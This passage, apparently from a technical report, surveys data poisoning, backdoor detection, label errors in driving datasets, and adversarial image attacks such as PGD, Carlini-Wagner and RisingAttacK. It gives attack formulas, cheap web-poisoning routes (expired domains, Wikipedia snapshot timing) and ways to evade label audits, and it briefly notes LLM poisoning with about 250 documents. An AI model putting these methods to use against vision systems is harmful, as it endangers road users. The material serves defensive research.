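After this step the clean images vary about equally in every direction, so a group of poisoned images stands out more. SPECTRE scores each image by its distance from the centre, with extra weight on directions that still show unusual variation. It deletes 1.5 times as many images as the defender believes are poisoned, and the developer trains a new model on the rest.

In one test, Hayase and colleagues added 250 altered truck images labelled "deer" to CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was 89.0% without a defence, 88.0% after the older spectral method and 0.1% after SPECTRE. With 125 altered images, the older method raised the rate from 62.7% to 83.4% because it deleted clean images and kept the poisoned ones. But to use SPECTRE, a real defender would have to guess how many images were poisoned.

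### Why a poisoned model is a poor judge of its labels

These cluster methods get their features from a model trained on the suspect labels. In October 2026, Dey and Islam tested how much this matters for FLIP by changing only the features and keeping the attack, the labels and the test the same.

The tests measured detection with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For an attack that made a network classify dogs as cats, the neighbour audit scored 0.546 on features from the poisoned model, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image network that had never received the dataset's labels.

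To test whether the first network's design caused the poor result, Dey and Islam trained the same design on the correct labels. The neighbour audit then scored 0.995, which shows that the false labels were the cause. A defender could not do this, since anyone with the correct labels does not need an audit.

Training adjusts all the network's weights, including those that produce the features, to fit the false labels. By the end, the relabelled dogs have features like those of cats, so their nearest neighbours are cats and the false label seems correct.

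The model's loss on each image separates wrong labels from correct ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.757. But to catch 90% of the wrong labels this way, a defender would also have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images, more than half the dataset. The trimmed prototype audit on DINOv2 features caught the same share while deleting 2,082 correctly labelled images.

DINOv2 features don't improve every method. Within the attacker's target class, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. This method ignores the labels and looks for a separate group of images, and training on the poisoned images had created that group.

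#### What the audit costs and what it misses

Dey and Islam also trained new models on the data that each defence kept. The table gives averages over three training runs for attacks that mislabelled 1,500 of 50,000 images.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
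| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE stopped the truck attack, as it had in the FLIP paper, but it deleted 20% of every class. The prototype audit did slightly better while deleting 6% of the data. It also took less computing time, because running DINOv2 once over the dataset took about 8% of the time needed to train the classifier, whereas SPECTRE requires a full extra training run to obtain its features.

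The comparison may somewhat understate SPECTRE's performance. Much of the waste came from deleting images in classes that the attacker had not targeted. Dey and Islam found that SPECTRE is roughly competitive on the dog attack when given the target class, which they say no defender would know. But Hayase and colleagues include a procedure for finding that class that succeeded in all their tests against attacks with a success rate above 33%. They did not test it on FLIP, which came later.

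About a quarter of the attack survived the prototype audit on the three harder pairs: 24.3% for dog to cat, 24.4% for cat to dog and 24.6% for car to truck. For dogs, ordinary confusion with cats explains part of what remained. The rest probably depends on how much the classes overlap. In the DINOv2 features, 265 dogs could be relabelled "cat" and still match the labels of at least half their neighbours, whereas no truck could be relabelled "deer" in this way. The count was also above zero for the other two pairs, but it did not predict how much of each attack would survive, and the researchers tested only one pair with a count of zero.

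A better detection score did not always lead to a safer model. In the dog-to-cat test, confident learning had a higher AUROC than the prototype audit, 0.959 against 0.951. But when both methods deleted the same number of images, the attack success rate of the retrained model was 67.3% after confident learning and 25.7% after the prototype audit. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 labels, but the defender deletes only the few thousand top-ranked images, and confident learning placed fewer of the wrong labels among them.

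An attacker who knows which audit the defender uses can choose label flips that evade it. When the flips were chosen to evade the prototype audit, it found only 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbour audit found 58.5%. Switching to the neighbour audit did not help much, though. When the defender deleted 5% of the data, the neighbour audit caught 45.0% of the flips and the prototype audit caught 28.4%. After retraining, the attack success rates were 22.2% and 24.2% respectively, too close to tell apart.

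Evading the audit also weakened the attack. Deleting data lowered the informed attacker's success rate by only 4 to 5 points, so the rate was below 30% even without an audit, compared with 94.7% for an attacker who ignored the audit. A stronger attacker might do better, since this one could choose which images to relabel but did not redesign the rest of the attack.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A developer who has only the finished model can look for the trigger itself. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, published a method for this in 2019. For each category y, a program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign ordinary images to y. The patch has a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how far each pixel is overwritten, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (replaced):

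x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The program then chooses m and Δ to minimise

L(f(x′), y) + λ · Σ|m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the patch works, and the second is small when the patch is small. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

A large enough patch can fool any model, even one without a backdoor, so the program compares patch sizes across categories. If making the model label every sign "speed limit" takes a much smaller patch than making it label every sign as anything else, "speed limit" is probably the target of a backdoor.

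One test used a classifier for 43 types of German traffic sign, with a white square of 4 by 4 pixels as the trigger. The method reconstructed a patch in the same place, with a total mask value of 14.7 compared with 16 for the real trigger. It distinguished all six backdoored models in the study from their clean versions. In a face recognition model with 1,283 categories, it found the real target but also flagged 23 categories that were not targets.

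Later work has found cases where the method fails. It relies on the trigger being small and effective, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that the method could not distinguish a model with a deliberately weakened backdoor from a clean one. A weak backdoor is less useful to an attacker, but misreading a sign only some of the time may still be dangerous. The method also works poorly on CLIP, a widely used model that links images to text. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) found that the method produced patches with success rates above 99% for both clean and backdoored versions of CLIP. *InverTune* (2025) adapts trigger reconstruction to such models and can also recover triggers that cover the whole image.

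### Starting from a few verified examples

Clean-label poisoning is harder to find by comparing labels with images, because the labels are correct. In October 2026, Han, Atefi and colleagues proposed in *SAGE* that defenders start with a few images that an expert has verified, including some known to be poisoned. Their standard set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

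They first train a network on a separate image collection to give similar images similar features. For every image i in the suspect dataset, they then calculate a weighted average over the verified images j:

gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two images' features, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how much extra weight the closest examples get. The method deletes the image if gᵢ is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 examples would score 2/22, or 0.09, so the method deletes only images that are much closer to the two poisoned examples than to the 20 clean ones.

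Han and colleagues tested SAGE, a method for finding altered training images, against three attacks. Each attack altered 500 images to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. In every setting, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 and deleted less than 2% of the data. After these deletions, at most 5% of the attacks succeeded. A competing method matched this result in one setting but deleted about 20,000 images, compared with about 900 for SAGE.

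Clean-label backdoors were harder to remove. Four of them succeeded about 90% to 94% of the time without a defence and 13% to 46% of the time after SAGE. When the researchers drew the clean examples at random rather than evenly from all classes, SAGE deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

The first two poisoned images are hard to find in practice. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. A company might find examples by investigating a failure, but by then the attack has already worked once. SAGE also relies on the remaining poisoned images resembling the known ones, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who deliberately varied the poisoned images. They also did not test it on flipped labels. SAGE's formula compares only images, so it has little information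 for detecting a false label on an ordinary photograph.

### What each method requires

The methods solve different problems, and few developers could use all of them.

| Method | What the defender must have | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour or prototype audit | The images, their labels and a network that represents such images well but has not learned from these labels | The true and false classes look different |
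| Confident learning | The images, their labels and a model that can predict labels it was not trained on | Errors depend on the class, not on the particular image |
| SPECTRE | The images, their labels, a model trained on them and an estimate of how many are poisoned | Poisoned images form a distinct group in the model's features |
| Neural Cleanse | The finished model and some correctly labelled images | The trigger is small and works on most images |
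| SAGE | The images, a separately trained network and a few verified images, some of them poisoned | Other poisoned images resemble the verified ones |

Many other defences require a larger set of images known to be clean, often 100 or 1,000. Han and colleagues point out that such a set can contain poisoned images. A single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detection method perform worse than guessing.

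Published results are also a weak guide to which method would work elsewhere. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST, and only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

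Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments for the review. On ImageNet, only one defence, Meta-Sift, kept attack success near zero while preserving useful accuracy, at roughly 66% to 80%, but on CIFAR-100 it left average clean accuracy at about 9% to 13%. Some defences lowered the accuracy of models that had no backdoor. In a separate test of trigger reconstruction, Neural Cleanse and two related tools detected BadNets but missed a clean-label attack called Narcissus. Every defence was run with its default settings, and careful tuning might have produced better results, although a developer who doesn't know whether there is an attack would have little basis for choosing other settings.

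The two studies from October 2026 share some of these weaknesses. Dey and Islam used only CIFAR-10 and one network design. DINOv2 already recognises the CIFAR-10 classes with 96.3% accuracy, so its features may be less helpful for images unlike those it learned from. Han and colleagues tested only one attack on a second collection of small images, where SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images and lowered the attack success rate from 30% to 10%. None of these results proves that an attack will fail, unlike the voting guarantee for poisoned data.

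### Detectors and driving data

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most of these methods rely on each image having one label. An object detector reports many objects per image, and a backdoor can affect them in several ways. A program that reconstructs triggers for a detector therefore has to search over objects and effects as well as categories. The ODSCAN method narrows this search. Another method, MIA, looks for disagreements between the part of a detector that proposes boxes and the part that classifies them, so it works only on two-stage detectors.

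Repairing a detector has received even less attention. In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues knew of only one repair method designed for backdoored detectors, and it too was limited to two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a newer method, which trains the detector further on adversarial images. Its experiments used traffic signs, so they are unusually relevant to cars. Across five types of trigger, fewer than half of the signs the attack was meant to hide still went undetected after the repair. The repair weakens an attack that hides nearly every sign, but it is far from removing the backdoor.

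Label audits should also work on some training data for object detectors. A developer could cut out each annotated box and compare it with similar boxes, which would probably expose a person labelled "stop sign". This would miss a person whose box the attacker had deleted, because there would be no label to check. To find that person, the developer would have to run another detector over the images and look for objects without annotations. Audits may also work less well on similar signs. Two speed limit signs that differ by one digit probably look more alike than a dog and a cat, and the audit left part of the attack in place even for dogs and cats.

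Neighbour audits can also miss wrong labels in video. A car's camera records the same sign in dozens of nearly identical frames, and labelling software that misreads the sign may give them all the same wrong label. Each frame's nearest neighbours then have the same wrong label, so the audit finds no disagreement. A developer could avoid this by comparing each frame only with frames from other drives, provided the software had read similar signs correctly in those frames.

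## Surveys of real datasets: accidental label errors and openings for an attacker

The tests of label audits counted a label as an error only if researchers had deliberately changed it. Real datasets also contain accidental errors, and a company looking for an attack has to search among them. The number of accidental errors depends on the dataset and, to a surprising degree, on the rules for counting them.

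### Errors in standard test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked ten widely used datasets (six of images, three of text and one of audio). It used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then had five paid online workers review each one, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a random sample of the flagged labels. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers confirmed it.

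On average, the workers rejected about half of the suspicious labels. This gave an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings. The true rates are probably higher because nobody checked the labels the program did not flag.

In ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or 5.8%. Only 1,428 of these had a clear replacement. For another 597, both the original label and the program's suggestion fitted the picture. For the rest, the workers disagreed or thought neither label fitted. Many of the "wrong" labels therefore come from giving one name to a picture that shows several things.

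Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models that Northcutt and colleagues tested. On the mislabelled images, however, large models gave the original wrong label more often than small models did, and the corrected label less often.

### Missing objects in driving data

In 2020 Roboflow, a computer vision company, checked 15,000 images by hand in a driving dataset from Udacity, an online school. It found problems in 4,986 (33%). Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no label, and some bounding boxes were duplicated, far too large or drawn around nothing. According to Sophos' *Self-driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians, cyclists*, 217 images had no labels although they showed vehicles, street lights or pedestrians.

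Udacity replied that it had made the dataset years earlier purely for teaching, and that its own car had not driven on public streets for several years. Roboflow's founder told Sophos that the dataset was unusually poor compared with those he had seen in other fields. The 33% is therefore a bad guide to the error rate in the data car companies use. It also looks worse than a share of labels would, because it is the share of images with errors. If every image showed ten objects and annotators made mistakes on 4% of objects, about a third of the images would contain at least one mistake.

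Research datasets also contain errors. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports that a manual search of 46 scenes from a public Lyft dataset found errors in 32. One scene lacked labels for 24 objects.

Researchers have audited KITTI, a collection of German street scenes from 2012, especially closely. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrians in 1,497 of its images for *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. Several annotators first searched each image for people. At least 11 others then judged whether each box contained a real human, and 11 more judged what the person was doing. The researchers used the answers to calculate the probability that each box contained a pedestrian.

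KITTI originally had 896 pedestrian labels in these images. The recheck found 228 missing pedestrians and 156 badly placed boxes, counting only people at least 25 pixels tall with a probability of at least 0.5. It excluded regions that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care" because they had not labelled everything there. Under other counting rules, the number of missing pedestrians ranged from 42 to 683.

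Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, extended the recheck to all of KITTI's object types and to three other datasets, including Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. The table gives their counts for KITTI and Cityscapes, with percentages of the original number of labels. "Clear objects" are at least 40 pixels tall and have a class probability of at least 0.8.

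| Dataset and counting rule | Missing objects | Badly placed boxes | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 22,710 (57.4%) | 7,167 (18.1%) | 1,026 (2.6%) |
| KITTI, clear objects | 961 (2.4%) | 2,174 (5.5%) | 479 (1.2%) |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,385 (3.8%) | 85 (0.1%) |
| Cityscapes, clear objects | 2,229 (3.6%) | 1,318 (2.1%) | 56 (0.1%) |

In the 2026 study's stricter counts, badly placed boxes outnumber missing objects in three of the four datasets, including KITTI. These counts don't quite support the study's conclusion that missing objects are the main kind of error in every dataset. Experts who reviewed a sample of images estimated that the original KITTI labels missed 41.5% of all visible objects and that the new labels still missed 11.6%.

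A smaller recheck of KITTI supports the same conclusion. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) started with 566 boxes, removed 41 and added 430. All but five of the additions were cars, mostly distant, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. *AutoVDC* (2025) reported just 39 previously unknown errors in KITTI, but its vision-language model judges only the cases that another model has already flagged as suspicious, so it can't find an object that the first model also missed.

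### Errors that repeat

Some errors come from the labelling procedure and so recur throughout a dataset. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found one in the three-dimensional boxes that annotators fit to lidar data. A rotating lidar typically takes a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at motorway speed moves about three metres in that time. The box should show where the car was at one fixed moment, but annotators seem to have fitted it to laser points from slightly earlier or later.

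To estimate the error, the researchers calculated paths that fitted the laser points and were physically possible for a vehicle. They did this for ten sequences from each of three datasets, two public and one private. Some of the original boxes were as much as 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel, and the error tended to grow with speed. The private dataset apparently belongs to the truck maker Traton, where most of the team works, so this is a rare look at a manufacturer's own labels. A second annotator would probably not have caught the errors, because anyone following the same procedure would make the same mistake.

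Other repeated errors are simpler. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) used a vision-language model to identify the make of vehicles in Waymo's public dataset and compared their expected dimensions with the human labels. The box around a Toyota Prius was 0.4 metres too wide because it included the mirrors. A Ford pickup's box was 0.92 metres too tall, apparently because of an aerial.

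*Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) examined WoodScape, a dataset for detecting dirt on car cameras, and found one cut-off annotation that affected the next 685 images. GLARE, a traffic sign dataset of 2,157 images, labels one sign per image, though many images show several. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the choice of sign is inconsistent even between neighbouring frames.

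### What the errors do to detectors

Accidental label errors can make a detector worse or make its test score misleading. The harm to the detector seems to be small at the error rates found in well-kept datasets. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) corrected labels in KITTI and BDD, another driving dataset, where it estimated the errors at no more than 3% of detections. The correction improved the detector's score by only about 0.5%. Larger numbers of artificial errors did much more harm, and missing labels did the most. Even one false box per image lowered the score by up to 6%.

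The effect on test scores can be far larger. In their 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues trained detectors on the original labels and scored them against both the original and the new labels. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false reports. On KITTI, the detector YOLOv8-L scored 74.7 against the original labels and 26.7 against the new ones. The score of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that can search for objects described in words, rose from 29.2 to 39.4.

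Detectors trained on KITTI had probably learned to ignore what its annotators ignored, while Grounding DINO had not and so lost points for reporting real objects that had no label. YOLOv8-L's 48-point fall overstates the danger, because many of the new objects are small or lie in regions that the dataset's makers had deliberately excluded, and a car may not need to find every distant parked vehicle. On Cityscapes, where the labels changed less, both detectors' scores rose.

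Misplaced boxes can also distort comparisons between detectors. Justo Miro and colleagues added random errors to the test labels of one public dataset, matching the size of the errors they had measured. A leading detector's score fell by 4.5 points, from 30.5 to 26.0, which is more than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best. They did not retrain a detector on corrected boxes, so it is unknown how much training on misplaced boxes harms a detector.

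### Accidents as cover for an attack

Annotators miss objects that are small, distant or half hidden, and they misplace boxes in ways that follow from their instructions. None of these errors is evidence of sabotage. An attacker planting a backdoor would instead make errors on images that contain a trigger, such as an umbrella or a yellow square.

But even a suspicious pattern of wrong labels can be accidental. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. One expert gave red cars as an example of a group that annotators had systematically mislabelled, perhaps because supervisors had interpreted the instructions differently. An attacker who wanted the colour red to trigger a backdoor would also mislabel red cars systematically.

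Accidental errors show how many wrong labels get past quality control, and an attacker could hide deliberate ones among them. Northcutt and colleagues found that 0.54% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 test set were wrong. If the 50,000 training labels are equally unreliable, about 270 of them are wrong by accident. Xu and colleagues needed only about 45 wrong labels for their attack on the same dataset.

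Checking a sample of labels by hand can miss an attack. One expert whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed described a 95% accuracy target, with all the checking done manually. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 labels just meets that target and an attacker then changes another 500. A reviewer who checks 1,000 labels at random should expect to find about 50 accidental errors and 5 planted ones. The planted errors would not stand out unless the reviewer noticed what they had in common.

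Software can't yet find label errors reliably. In tests on real errors in Cityscapes, the best method in the 2026 study by Penquitt and colleagues found 44% of them, and only 28% of its warnings were correct. That method simply took the objects a detector found that had no matching label and ranked them by confidence, yet it beat three specialised tools on all four datasets. Careful human checking is slow. In the 2025 study of KITTI's pedestrians, the full procedure took nearly four minutes of human time per box, and the quickest kind of relabelling introduced more errors than it removed.

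Some planted errors would be harder to spot than others. A pedestrian's deleted label looks like an ordinary oversight, since missing labels are common. Wrong classes are rare in Cityscapes, so a few hundred people labelled "stop sign" would stand out there. This is mildly reassuring, because in the experiments on detectors, deleting labels, which is harder to spot, was usually the less reliable way to plant a backdoor.

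### Where driving labels come from

Driving labels reach a developer by several routes, and different people have a chance to change them on each.

| Source | Who could alter the labels or what a model learns from them | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted annotators | An annotator, a supervisor or an intruder at the labelling company | A second annotator; records of who changed what |
| Automatic labelling | Anyone who can tamper with the labelling model, or fool it with an object in the scene | Human review; comparison with a different model |
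| Fleet recordings | Someone who places objects beside the road; an insider who selects or edits recordings | Mixing data from many places; tests of the retrained model |
| Public datasets | The publisher, or someone who gains control of the files after publication | Comparing each file with a fingerprint of the original |
| Pretrained models | The publisher, or someone who poisoned the data it was trained on | A search for hidden triggers |

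The interviews by Saeeda and colleagues give the most detail on contracted work. A carmaker's requirements may pass through several suppliers and can reach the annotators incomplete or altered. One expert complained of instructions 140 pages long. Others reported that annotators often didn't know what the labels were for, and that there were too few reviewers for the amount of data.

Poor record-keeping, another recurring complaint, is a security problem as well as a quality problem. Without a record of who made each change, a company that discovers a false label can't easily tell whether the annotator was careless or dishonest. The study doesn't measure how common these problems are. Its participants were describing quality failures, and it doesn't report that any of them had seen an attack.

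Software now does part of the labelling. In the interviews, one expert described annotators who approved a tool's suggested labels because they trusted the tool too much. Some projects label their data without any human supervision. *SteerVLA* (2026), for example, describes a driving model trained on labels from a fully automatic pipeline.

Automatic labels can be poor. In *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching*, Bhaskar and Bhattacharya (2025) used a vision-language model to label KITTI and trained a small detector on those labels. With a training method designed to tolerate wrong labels, the detector scored 46.6%, compared with 31.1% for a baseline. Adding human labels for a tenth of the data raised the score to 58.0%. Newer labelling models may do better, but the more datasets one model labels, the more an attacker gains by corrupting it. Jha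 and colleagues have shown that a backdoor can pass from one model to another through labels alone.

Fleet recordings are harder for an outsider to influence, except by the roadside methods described earlier, such as misleading billboards. Waymo's simulation tests of retrained models could still miss a backdoor, because the simulated scenes are unlikely to contain the trigger.

### Buying a place in a training set

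Public datasets and pretrained models can expose a developer to attacks by strangers. Some of the largest image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the picture at an address can change after the list is published.

When a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address, so the attack requires no hacking. The attacker can't change the caption, but can choose an address whose caption suits the attack. For LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures, or roughly 40,000. Older lists were more exposed. Expired domains held 6.5% of the images in a collection of faces from 2010, compared with 0.7%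 of those in LAION-400M, from 2021.

To find out whether people still download these lists, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They tested the effect of false pictures on their own copy of LAION-400M and served none to the people downloading. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, a model trained on the data misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of trials.

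A second attack uses timing. Many text datasets include copies of Wikipedia, which publishes a snapshot of its English edition twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but the snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A false edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it minutes later. They made no such edits, but estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. The estimate ignores defences such as blocking the attacker's account.

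The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten image datasets. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with a *cryptographic hash* for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes in any way. The researchers also wrote an option for the most popular download program that lets it check these codes. For Wikipedia, they proposed copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until trusted editors had reviewed recent changes. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness.

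Checking images against their hashes stops the expired-domain attack, but it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images listed in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A developer who requires a match therefore loses most of the data. Perhaps for this reason, three large datasets published after the warning had no image hashes.

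For a car company, the danger is mostly indirect. Driving datasets such as KITTI usually come as fixed files, so buying an expired domain wouldn't alter their images. But a company might start from a general image model trained on web pictures, or use one to label its recordings. In the BadNets experiments, retraining on Swedish signs weakened a backdoor but did not remove it. Carlini and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive retraining for driving.

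#### Mismatched captions as a form of protest

People who poison web images are not necessarily hostile to the model's users. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for artists and other image owners whose images are collected by companies for training despite requests not to. The tool targets image generators, which learn from captioned images.

In the simplest version of the attack, the owner puts pictures of cats online with captions about dogs. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs can make a generator draw cats when a user asks for a dog, but software can easily spot the mismatch. The Nightshade tool hides the mismatch by slightly changing a picture of a dog so that its features in an image model resemble those of a cat. The picture still looks like a correctly captioned dog to a person, but the generator learns to connect the word "dog" with cats.

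In tests on the image generator SDXL, fewer than 100 altered training images were enough to corrupt its response to a word, and 50 gave a high chance of making it draw a cow when prompted with "car". So few can work because even a huge collection has relatively little material on any one subject. For example, only about 0.1% of the captions in one set of 600 million images mention dogs. Shan and colleagues also found that the damage spread to related words.

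This result concerns image generators and doesn't show that 50 images could corrupt a car's detector. It could affect a car company that trains on generated street scenes, though someone would probably notice cows in the images. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that about 250 documents were enough to poison a language model, regardless of its size. That finding may not carry over to vision, because a written trigger can be identical every time, while a camera rarely records an object the same way twice.

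### Known cases

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one match in the smaller dataset, which belonged to a domain trader who was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. When they published in 2023, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

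It is still not known whether anyone has poisoned the training data of a production vehicle. Gupta and Passerone include data poisoning among eight kinds of attack on car vision systems, which establishes that it is possible but not that it has happened. The real cases that NIST describes involved spam filters and malware scanners. Outsiders can't repeat Carlini and colleagues' search on a carmaker's private recordings, and the company itself could overlook a backdoor.

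## Experiments with altered image files

An attacker who can't reach the training data can still alter the images that a trained model receives. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make an accurate image-recognition network give a wrong answer. The same altered images often fooled other networks, including some trained on different images.

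The best-known example is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow and colleagues published a year later. A network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then used their fast gradient sign method to change every pixel value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

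### Finding a small change that works

The fast gradient sign method can miss because it takes only one step. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. It looks for the change δ that raises the loss most while no pixel value moves by more than e:

maximise L(F(x + δ; Θ), z) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ e for every i

Each step is

xₖ₊₁ = P[xₖ + a · sign(∇ₓ L(F(xₖ; Θ), z))]

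where a is the step size and P, the projection, pulls any value that has passed the limit back to it. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, the limit is 8 brightness levels and each step is 2. After four upward steps the pixel is at 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

The *Carlini-Wagner attack* turns the problem round. It looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer t:

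minimise ‖δ‖₂ + c · max(0, maxⱼ≠ₜ Zⱼ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ))

Here Zⱼ is the network's raw score for category j, before it converts the scores into probabilities. If "stop sign" scores 7 and the target, "speed limit", scores 4, the second term is 3c. That term reaches zero once no other category scores higher than "speed limit", and from then on the program only has to shrink the change. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the program tries several values.

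### Steering angles

In 2019 Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues applied the Carlini-Wagner attack to two networks that steer from a camera image (*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*). They trained both on 33,608 images from a Udacity driving challenge, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. One network, Epoch, was fairly small, and the other was much larger and followed a design from the chipmaker Nvidia.

In a simplified version of the task, the two networks chose between left, straight and right, and classified 90% and 86% of ordinary images correctly. The researchers then altered each of 300 images twice, once to produce each wrong answer. With no limit on the size of the change, every attempt succeeded. For the Epoch network, a change with an L2 length of 0.82 was enough in all cases, which averages slightly less than one brightness level per pixel value.

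The Nvidia-style network needed a length of 121, and Chernikova and colleagues suggest that its complexity made it more robust, but this is doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the paper specifies, no change to an image of this size can be longer than about 222. A length of 121 would therefore transform the picture, yet the altered images look only a little darker. The figure may instead refer to values from 0 to 255. The change would then be about half a level per pixel value, which is less than the Epoch network needed.

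They also attacked a version of the Epoch network that predicts the steering angle itself. A number has no category boundary to cross, so they replaced the second term of the attack with the squared error:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ − c · (F(x + δ) − y)²

where F is the predicted angle and y the true one. Across 100 images, the squared error grew by a factor of 2.4 in the median case, more than 20 in the worst tenth and 69 at most. Taking square roots, the error itself became about 1.6 times as large in the median case and 8 times at most. Such ratios can look dramatic when the original error was tiny. In one example the predicted angle moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees, so the car would have turned left less sharply than it should.

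A two-degree error could matter in a bend if it persisted. But the researchers scored each image separately, without a car or a simulator, so the experiment can't show whether a car would leave its lane or correct itself a few frames later.

### Thirty wrong answers in a chosen order

Newer attacks give finer control over the output. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) introduced RisingAttacK, which lets an attacker choose a network's highest-ranked answers and their order. For a photograph of a cat, the attacker might choose "car", "tree" and "table" as the top three.

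The program first calculates how strongly each relevant score responds to each pixel. It treats these responses as exactly linear, finds the smallest change to the image that would then put the scores in the required order, applies it and recalculates. It repeats these steps several times because the real network is not linear. The responses also give a small set of pixel patterns that affect the ranking, and the final change is a weighted mixture of such patterns.

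Paniagua and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet photographs with two conventional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and two vision transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-B. The attack beat the best earlier method on a measure that combines success rate with the size of the change. In one example, they altered a picture of a redshank, a wading bird, to obtain 30 randomly chosen labels in order, starting with "mask" and "analog clock". Only some of the changes in that example stayed within 8 levels per pixel value, a common threshold for calling a change invisible.

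NC State, the researchers' university, calls these the four most commonly used vision AI programs in a press release. In the Chinese version that AlphaGalileo distributed, Wu says the attack could make an AI system detect a car in one of two identical-looking images but not in the other, and mentions pedestrians and stop signs as possible targets. However, all four models classify whole photographs, and the attack requires access to their weights. The paper is good evidence that newer network designs are still fragile, but much weaker evidence about detectors in cars.

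### When the model is unknown

An attacker without the weights can't calculate the gradient directly, but can build a substitute network and rely on transfer. The attacker sends the target some images, records its outputs and trains the substitute to reproduce them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, a 2018 survey, describes how the attacker can create further images to send by moving the existing ones in the directions to which the substitute's output is most sensitive.

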